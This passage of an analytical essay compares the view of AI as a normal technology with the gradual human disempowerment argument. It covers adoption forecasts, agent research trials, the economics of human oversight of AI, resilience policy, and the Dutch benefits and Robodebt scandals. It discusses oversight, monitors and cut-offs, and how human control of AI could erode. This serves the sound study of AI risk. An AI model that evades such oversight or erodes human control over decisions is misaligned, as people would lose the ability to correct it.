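| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether people work better with the product | The gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably |
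| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they could be neglecting something equally important now. This limit on methods matters least to the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

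Products take longer because a system that usually works may still make too many mistakes to be sold. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but that took more than two decades. Their mistakes could kill people, so developers could extend the tests only gradually.

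Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. Even where errors matter less, people need time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

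The last stage is the slowest, and the main example is the electrification of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power had done little for productivity nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories had been laid out around a steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

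The analogy suggests that AI will not transform a hospital or a tax office until people reorganise the institution. American data for 2026 still fit this view. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

### The case for fast adoption

Two weeks before the essay came out, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. They answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their biggest disagreement with the essay is about self-improvement. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome the limits the essay describes. They also object that the essay looks at the most cautious users of AI, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption.

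The AI Futures Project argues that people can fit AI into their work almost without effort because it is very general and in some ways resembles a human colleague. A doctor can get feedback on a treatment plan by typing it into a chatbot, without the meetings, contract and staff training a hospital needs when it buys a sepsis tool. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

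Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Access to a chatbot is a poor indicator of how long people use it or what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

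The 76% and 12% figures almost certainly measure different behaviours. A doctor who checks a drug dose with ChatGPT might count towards the first but not the second. Neither figure shows how often doctors changed their minds because of an AI's answer, which would be more relevant to whether they are handing over decisions.

The *AI 2027* team also thinks that three adopters matter far more than the rest: AI companies, governments and armed forces. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The team concedes that factories will be slower. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay. This is a significant gap here, because Kulveit and colleagues count a state's need for soldiers as part of implicit alignment.

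The two sides also disagree about what the two decades of slow progress on self-driving cars show. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the *AI 2027* team sees the slow progress as a sign that AI still learns inefficiently, which could change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important bottlenecks are outside the AI, so designing better AI cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

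More efficient learning would probably speed up product development more than the reform of an aviation authority. But the example of the doctors is still a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because if staff use AI on their own initiative, an institution can come to depend on it before anyone has decided how it should be used. People would start to rely on AI long before the institution had finished reorganising, which would still take decades.

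### How the forecasts have held up

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their own view would have failed if strong AGI were built within ten years.

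Neither side expected strong AGI before 2029. Both sides thought early 2029 would probably look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. They also thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris.

The forecast about jobs has held so far. Total employment has kept growing in the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, even though employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

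The forecast about science has done worse. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier-Stokes problem. Asterisk's essay makes no exception for mathematics, so the fairest verdict is that the forecast has failed there and remains open for the experimental sciences. One could argue that mathematics is not a science. This defence has some force, since a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while a new drug has to work in patients. A weaker defence is that people had posed the problems.

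Both sides made this mistake, so it doesn't favour either theory. Narayanan and Kapoor also anticipated this kind of news. They write in the *guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. So only evidence about adoption and its effects could refute that expectation.

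There is also evidence that AI is weaker than the mathematical results suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor helped set up CRUX, a project that tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on realistic work instead of exam questions. In its first test, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent lost track of where some credentials were stored. Building and publishing an app is arguably harder than booking a flight, though a single success does not establish reliability.

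The second test was much more ambitious. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and a separate budget for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

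The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and wrote up their findings, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. But they lacked judgement. They began with ideas much like the human authors' ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

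Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a well-known position to defend, which they acknowledge. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one test with an OpenAI model, and a larger study had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine leading agents wrote a total of 135 follow-ups to existing scientific papers, and none met the standard scientists had set.

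The mathematical proofs and the rejected papers are compatible if AI does better on work that is easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifiable answer and on open-ended ones. Agents have beaten expert researchers at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model, but there is no such score for deciding which question is worth asking.

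Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so it matters to them whether AI can do research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of some parts of research would do little if the rest stayed slow. The effect depends on how much stays slow. Research would go about twice as fast if people still had to do half of the work at the old speed, but nearly five times as fast if they had to do only a fifth, which would be a dramatic change.

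### What a slow handover leaves open

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on rapid adoption. If organisations each year handed over 3% of the decisions that people still make, people would lose half of their decisions in about 23 years and nearly four-fifths in fifty. No single year would look like a turning point, and the process would fit within the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take.

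Slow adoption therefore answers the second premise only if institutions use the time well. Some of the necessary reforms are clear enough, such as taxes that don't depend on wages. But institutions would have to carry them out, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly precisely because institutions change slowly. A parliament that takes ten years to settle who is liable for an AI doctor's mistakes may take just as long to reform the tax system.

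Kapoor and colleagues now give this problem more weight. They call established institutions an important source of stability but say these institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. That position is more demanding than the one in Aalborg University's summary of the original essay, which describes existing institutions as sufficient.

There may also be less time than the comparison with electricity implies. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes a study in which researchers expect AI to change work gradually rather than suddenly, giving workers more time to adapt. They also project that by 2029, AI could complete most of the tasks they studied at a minimally sufficient quality 80% to 95% of the time. Workers and firms might still take decades to adjust, but decisions about how to adjust would begin much sooner.

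Slow lawmaking can even speed up adoption, because current law makes AI cheaper than employing people until lawmakers change it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer who hires a person has to pay at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while few comparable rules or costs apply to AI.

The electrification of factories can also serve as a warning. Electric motors became worth having when owners rebuilt their factories around them, but after rebuilding, owners could hardly go back to steam.

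Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people have depended on electricity for a century without losing control to it. But an electric motor does not choose what the factory makes. Applying the comparison to AI requires a reason to think people would keep making the choices, and the forecast about supervision is meant to provide that reason.

### How long firms would pay for supervision

Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour. Much factory work today is programming machines, monitoring them and dealing with breakdowns. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar change in mental work, with people increasingly specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

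Proponents of AI as normal technology prefer methods from engineering and computer security to having a person approve every step. If a person had to approve every step, they write, either the approval would become a formality or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. Instead, auditors could test a system before and during its use, monitoring software could alert a person when something unusual happened, and an automatic cut-off could stop the system if it crossed a set limit.

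Proponents of AI as normal technology expect firms to pay for controls on AI mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Their evidence is the self-driving industry, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example covers only a few companies in one industry. It also supports regulation at least as much as market forces, because regulators took away Cruise's licence.

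Kulveit and colleagues predict the opposite, that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies that give AI more control. Either side could be right, depending on how reliable the AI is.

Suppose a human check costs $20 per case and an undetected mistake costs the firm $1,000. If AI gets 5% of cases wrong, a check that catches every mistake prevents an average of $50 in losses per case, so it is worth paying for. If AI gets only 1% wrong, the check prevents only $10 in losses but still costs $20, so a firm that kept it would be at a disadvantage. Competition would then push firms to supervise AI while it was unreliable and to stop as it improved, even though it still made mistakes.

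If the law made the firm pay $10,000 for each mistake, checking would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation should reinforce the market's incentive to keep people in control. If AI became reliable enough, regulation might have to replace that incentive.

The quality of the supervision matters too. If a tired supervisor caught only half of the mistakes, the check would be half as useful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the mental abilities that good oversight needs. Their paper is a position paper, not an experiment, but if they are right, firms could end up dropping supervision because it had stopped working.

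### Whether supervisors have any influence

The best evidence that work is already moving towards supervision comes from *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study of more than twenty large companies. *Humans in the Loop* drew on interviews and meetings held by an MIT working group between 2023 and 2025. The companies were in health care, retail, manufacturing and finance, including insurance and property. Across all of these sectors, the human role shifted from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. Some customer service workers, for example, stopped talking to customers and supervised a bot's conversations instead.

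None of the companies was trying to automate every task in a job. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network near Boston, AI drafted replies to patients' messages, and doctors and nurses could edit the drafts. A doctor who can still rewrite the reply has lost very little influence, and may have more time for decisions that matter more. On busy days, though, doctors will probably often send the draft unedited.

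The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used AI for a different purpose. To apply for approval of a new drug, its staff had to collect contributions from many experts around the company, which took about six months. They hoped to cut this to three or four months by having AI predict what the experts would say from documents the experts had already written. The person in charge of the application would supervise the AI and would still need to know what a good answer looked like. But experts who were not consulted could not say that circumstances had changed, or object to the application itself.

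Armstrong and Shah also found that supervisory work varies greatly in quality. Nuclear power station operators do interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less. Some jobs with generative AI involve interpreting difficult information, and others consist of tediously reading its output. Employers largely decide which kind of job they create, although workers often have considerable freedom in how they use the tools.

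The study is less informative about power. Many interviewees were managers rather than the people whose jobs had changed, and managers may overestimate how much say a supervisor has. The companies were also large and well established, so the study doesn't show what happens when a new competitor starts with hardly any staff.

Supervising AI gives people influence if they have the authority to stop it and know enough to tell when they should. A nuclear operator has both the authority and the training. Someone who approves several hundred AI decisions a day, and has to justify every delay, may have neither in practice. The knowledge could also become scarcer. People usually learn to judge work by doing it, and employers in occupations exposed to AI are already hiring fewer of the young workers who would learn this way.

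Judgement may not remain a human speciality either. In the CRUX experiment, AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts round after round and raised many of the objections the human experts later made, though the experts were better at recognising which objections were fatal. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. If AI gets better at identifying fatal objections too, other AI systems could do much of the checking.

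Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also about the share of human jobs that involve supervision, not the number of jobs. If an insurer gave the work of its hundred claims clerks to AI and kept five of them to oversee it, all its remaining claims jobs would be supervisory. The prediction would have come true, but the other 95 clerks would have lost whatever influence they had over how the company treats its customers.

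Even excellent supervision only ensures that AI does what the organisation wants. Suppose the government orders a tax office with five hundred officials to harass its opponents. If enough officials refuse, the government cannot carry out the order. If five supervisors run the same office with reliable AI, they can also refuse, but the government then needs to find only five willing replacements.

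## Why normal-technology proponents call structural harm serious but not existential

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a government or a company could turn well-controlled AI against the public, and they rank such dangers above the ones that most worry AI safety researchers. The third part of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute ends with a list of large-scale harms that AI could cause without a sudden catastrophe, including entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, concentrated power, mass surveillance, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. Most of these are structural harms, which come from how institutions use a technology and who holds power in them, rather than from a single fault or bad actor.

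They write that if AI is a normal technology, these structural harms matter far more than the catastrophes they discuss earlier in the essay, such as an advanced AI acting against its users' intentions. But they think the harms are "unlikely to be existential", so they reject the sixth premise of the gradual disempowerment argument.

### Why structural harm ranks above misalignment

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war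 isn't speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

Normal-technology proponents also expect organisations to notice a misaligned system early. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, the organisation would stop using it long before trusting it with important decisions.

Structural harm has many precedents. The Industrial Revolution, for example, brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to amplify existing problems similarly, as people and organisations use it to pursue their own interests.

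They compare their ranking to Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risk, from an abrupt event such as an AI takeover, and accumulative risk, from many lesser harms that build up to a catastrophe. Their view is closer to the accumulative one but differs from Kasirzadeh's in two ways. Her account still relies largely on attackers such as hackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They also doubt that the harms would add up to an existential catastrophe.

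Only the second difference separates them from Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička treats Kasirzadeh's account and Kulveit's as two versions of the same gradual scenario, but Kulveit's does not depend on attackers. In it, firms cut costs, governments look for revenue and audiences choose what they like, which is close to the current path of capitalism.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay three months after *Gradual Disempowerment*. Neither they nor Rishi Bommasani, who has since joined them on several projects, appears to have responded to the paper directly, so their view of it has to be inferred from what they write about structural harm in general.

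One of their own examples casts some doubt on the inference. They argue that market forces and light regulation made self-driving cars safer, but admit that neither worked well for social media. People can easily trace a crash to a car, while researchers still disagree about what social media feeds do to society. A slow loss of human influence would be even harder to trace to any one product, so social media is probably the better precedent.

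### Resilience and non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments face a dilemma because defending against one AI risk can worsen another. Containing a superintelligence might require a few authorities to control all powerful AI, but protecting people from companies and governments that use AI for their own ends often requires making powerful AI more widely available.

Normal-technology proponents therefore oppose non-proliferation, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for building it or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They expect such limits to be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also expect the limits to reduce competition. If most applications relied on a few models, a flaw in one model would expose all the applications built on it, much as computer worms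 could spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

The alternative they recommend is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and harm while keeping its core functions. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- funding research, requiring transparency and giving governments more technical expertise
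- building early warning systems, requiring reports of harm and protecting whistleblowers
- promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators

They hope people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on the first three groups. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson accepted their view of jobs but wanted stronger government powers against dangerous AI. They replied that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck and open-weight models are only months behind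 the best closed ones. A government that tried to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, they argued, would need increasing control over what companies and researchers could publish.

The reply is fairly convincing on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which it mainly addressed. Hospitals can patch their software and DNA suppliers can screen orders, whichever AI an attacker uses. It is harder to identify a comparable defence for citizens whose government no longer needs them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophes and should have been clearer that it also has an important role in dealing with more diffuse risks.

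Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have neglected resilience because legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and the American government has accumulated many points where someone can block a decision. Restricting AI companies is more tempting because the executive branch can do it alone. If they are right, resilience depends on patient, competent government, which they say the United States often lacks.

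Narayanan and Kapoor follow the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens in defining resilience by a system's core values as well as its functions. The definition leaves open whether people's influence over the system is one of those values, and resilience protects them from gradual disempowerment only if it is. A tax office that kept collecting revenue throughout the transition to AI would have kept its core function even if no citizen or official could influence it any longer.

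### How the two sets of proposals compare

Kulveit and colleagues also recommend policies, most of which measure human influence, limit that of AI or strengthen that of people:

| Aim | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Track how much of the economy, culture and government AI runs | Monitor how people use AI, and collect reports of failures |
| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, tax AI revenue | Regulate risky uses sector by sector, tax AI companies to pay for the arts and journalism |
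| Strengthen people's influence | Make democracy faster and more representative, develop AI delegates that speak for people | Support the free press and fair labour markets, teach people about AI, make it widely available |

The two sides could easily cooperate on measurement, although they would collect different data. An incident register would record failures like that of New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law. It would not show that a ministry had stopped consulting its own staff because an AI system gave good answers faster. Detecting that change would require tracking who makes the decisions.

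The two sides also agree on taxing AI to support people, but they would probably disagree about broad limits on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike rules that classify decisions only as fully automated or not, because such rules discourage the audits and automatic monitoring they favour. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecast of human disempowerment is such a belief. A law that kept AI from deciding benefit claims would fail their test if its only justification were that forecast, but it might pass if AI were already wrongly refusing claims.

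Their objection to non-proliferation, by contrast, mostly does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose limits on what institutions let AI decide and own, not on who can obtain a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about gradual loss of control. It traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who cannot afford basic necessities. People want capable AI, so there is little to prevent at the start of the path. Most of the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend intervening at the same stage.

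The sharpest conflict is over wide access to AI, which prevents one company from dominating everyone else but strengthens the competition that the second premise depends on. A single insurer that controlled its market could keep its hundred claims clerks after AI became cheaper and accept a lower profit. Ten insurers with the same AI would find that much harder, because any of them could undercut the others by dismissing its clerks. Restricting access would relieve some of that pressure, but it would give the few companies that had AI a great deal of power, including the power to dismiss their clerks anyway. Labour law and taxes avoid this choice within one country because they apply to all ten insurers, but they don't apply to a competitor abroad.

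### STABL and its chart

On 10 November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They explain its outlook with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take bottlenecks, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia, between a new capability and its effects.

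They put technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, at the top left. They place many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing progress in AI capabilities. The bottom right is for people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. STABL is at the top right, with those who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. Its founders call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central.

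Gradual disempowerment belongs at the top of the chart because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better than people at nearly everything. Its horizontal position is less clear. Their argument is largely about how institutions work and doesn't need a superintelligence that overpowers them, which puts it on the right, near STABL. But they also expect competition to gradually weaken the bottlenecks, a slower version of what the determinists predict. On balance, the top right fits better because they give institutions a central role and look for ways to reform them.

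The chart has no axis for who gains or loses when a bottleneck disappears. In Kapoor and colleagues' example from medicine, determinists say AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. STABL's founders want to ask how to speed up trials, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers.

That would greatly benefit patients. But a trial is slow partly because it needs people who can refuse, such as volunteers, doctors and members of ethics committees. In medicine, better drugs may justify losing some of those refusals. The same reform in a police force or a tax office would remove officials who could refuse an unjust order. An organisation that studies bottlenecks should record which ones also protect people.

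### What the word "existential" adds

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. People could be disempowered in this sense while surviving and even living in comfort, so the dispute over the word "existential" is mainly about whether they could repair the damage, and less about how bad it would be at its worst.

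The Industrial Revolution gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 1847 the British Parliament limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours, twenty years before it gave many working men in the towns the vote. The reform reached people who had almost no formal power, but the mill owners still needed their labor, and strikes had stopped mills across Lancashire in 1842. This history shows that people can recover from severe structural harm while others depend on their work, but not what would happen if nobody depended on it.

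Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their forecast to a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and people still control it. They write "We do not know" about what comes afterwards. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Kulveit and colleagues make their strongest claims about the period after this forecast ends. Both views could be right if structural harm stayed repairable for decades and then became irreparable.

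A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose people make 75 of every 100 important decisions in a society, and AI systems make the other 25. Each year people hand over 3% of the decisions they still make and take back 9% of those that AI makes. Both come to 2.25 decisions, so the split stays the same. Then a crisis reduces the number that people make. The outcome depends on whether people can still take back 9% a year or whether that rate falls as their influence shrinks. The last column assumes that halving people's share of decisions cuts the rate to a quarter.

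| Decisions people make | Handed over each year | Taken back at a constant rate | Taken back at a shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.5 |

In a society where people regain their lost share at a constant rate, they recover from any loss. If the rate instead shrinks as their share falls, they can still recover from a fall to 50, but below 25 they lose more each year than they regain, and their share drifts towards zero. The two societies look identical at 75 and both recover from a moderate crisis, so past recoveries alone cannot rule out a point of no return.

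The speed of recovery is more informative. After the fall to 50, people regain a net 3 decisions in the first year at the constant rate, but only half a decision at the shrinking rate. Researchers could look for the same pattern in organisations that have tried to take work back from AI, recording how long it took to find people who could still do the work, what it cost, and whether a supplier or owner blocked the change. If organisations that had handed over more found it much harder to reverse, that would support Kulveit and colleagues, while little or no increase in difficulty would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Even then, the result might not apply to a whole industry, because an insurer could not hire clerks trained at another if all insurers had stopped training them.

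The evidence does not yet settle the matter, and neither side can reliably estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe because researchers have neither similar past cases nor precise models to base them on. The same objection applies to their own word "unlikely" and to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the risk is substantial. But research can partly answer whether recovery gets harder as people lose influence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy.

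Whether people can always take decisions back from AI would affect when governments should act. If they can, a government can let institutions experiment with AI and correct the mistakes later. Otherwise, it has to protect the means of correction first, for example by keeping enough trained officials to run a tax office without AI, even when they seem an unnecessary expense.

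## What AI ethics research had documented before 2025

The Netherlands and Australia each needed years to take decisions back from automated systems that were harming their citizens. The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits. Australia's welfare department demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people because of a faulty calculation. AI ethics scholars were studying cases like these well before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, so they have some grounds for saying they had already described its subject.

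### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, the Dutch tax office has run a scheme that helps parents pay for childcare. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. It argued in effect that the tax office had so many benefits to pay that it should operate like a machine, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry.

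In 2009 tax officials asked the state's lawyer what they could do about parents who had not paid their share of childcare costs. The lawyer suggested reducing the allowance, but thought a case could be made for cancelling all of it. The officials chose to cancel it, and later did the same for administrative mistakes such as a missing signature.

Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000, and the parents paid €900 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would have taken back about €90, but the tax office demanded the full €9,000, which the parents had already spent on childcare. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

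The Dutch tax office began to use computers more after 2013, when the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits using fake addresses. Politicians wanted stricter checks. The tax office used a self-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, to pick out suspicious ones, which officials then checked by hand. One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this discriminatory.

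The model therefore helped people decide whom to suspect, but they decided what happened next themselves and did much of the damage without it. A special team investigated childcare agencies, and the tax office stopped payments to whole groups of parents before looking at them individually. Its managers assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong, though they had no figures to support this. The tax office also received €25 million for the checks and had to recover that sum every year by cutting incorrect benefits.

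Parents could object, but the tax office explained its decisions poorly, answered objections slowly and did not review them independently of the original decision. It also rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal repayment plan, on the grounds that the parents were guilty of malice or gross negligence. Those parents had 24 months to pay. If they could not, the tax office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

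The courts made matters worse. Tax officials had chosen a strict reading of the law, and the Council of State, which is also the country's highest administrative court, made that reading close to obligatory by accepting full recovery for years. In 2012 a junior finance minister wanted to ask one group of parents only for their unpaid share, but after a new ruling his officials advised him that he had no legal option except full recovery.

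The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but ministers regarded this as an isolated case for nearly two years. The court changed its position in October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportionate repayments that December. In January 2021 the whole government resigned. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that each family was promised at least €30,000 in compensation. Social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

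A second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), added that MPs and journalists had pushed for a tougher fraud policy. It concluded that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place.

NL Times (2026) reported in June that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Officials had assumed that their own records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had received no letter. The ministry says it cannot establish how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

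### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt used much simpler technology and gave it more authority. Australia pays income support based on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The welfare department's system divided that total evenly between the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

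Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other thirteen fortnights. Averaged over the year, their income is $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $175 for each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits. The person gets a bill for $2,275, possibly with a 10% penalty, even though they earned nothing in those fortnights and claimed correctly.

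Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission into Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week and aimed to complete most cases without any staff.

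Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. If nobody answered, the system averaged the recipient's income and raised the debt.

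Officials had good reason to distrust the method from the start. In 2014 the department's own analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers warned that year that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

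People who appealed could win their own cases without helping anyone else. Members of a tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the individual debts, did not appeal, and went on averaging. It could ignore these rulings more easily because the tribunal did not publish them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into Robodebt in 2017. Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and later gave it to him with a false explanation. He accepted their assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then cited his report as proof that it was.

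Two court cases ended the practice. While preparing its defence, the government asked its Solicitor-General for advice, and in September 2019 he said that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging that November. In May 2020 it announced refunds of $746 million to about 381,000 people, and it wrote off debts of $1.751 billion in total.

A court approved another $475 million in compensation for Robodebt on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, an average of $3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

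The department still relied on people, because its online system worked so badly that it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* pointed out that Robodebt was not technically AI, because it applied fixed rules. It is therefore good evidence that a government can hand over authority to an incapable system, though poor evidence of what capable AI can do.

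### Where responsibility went

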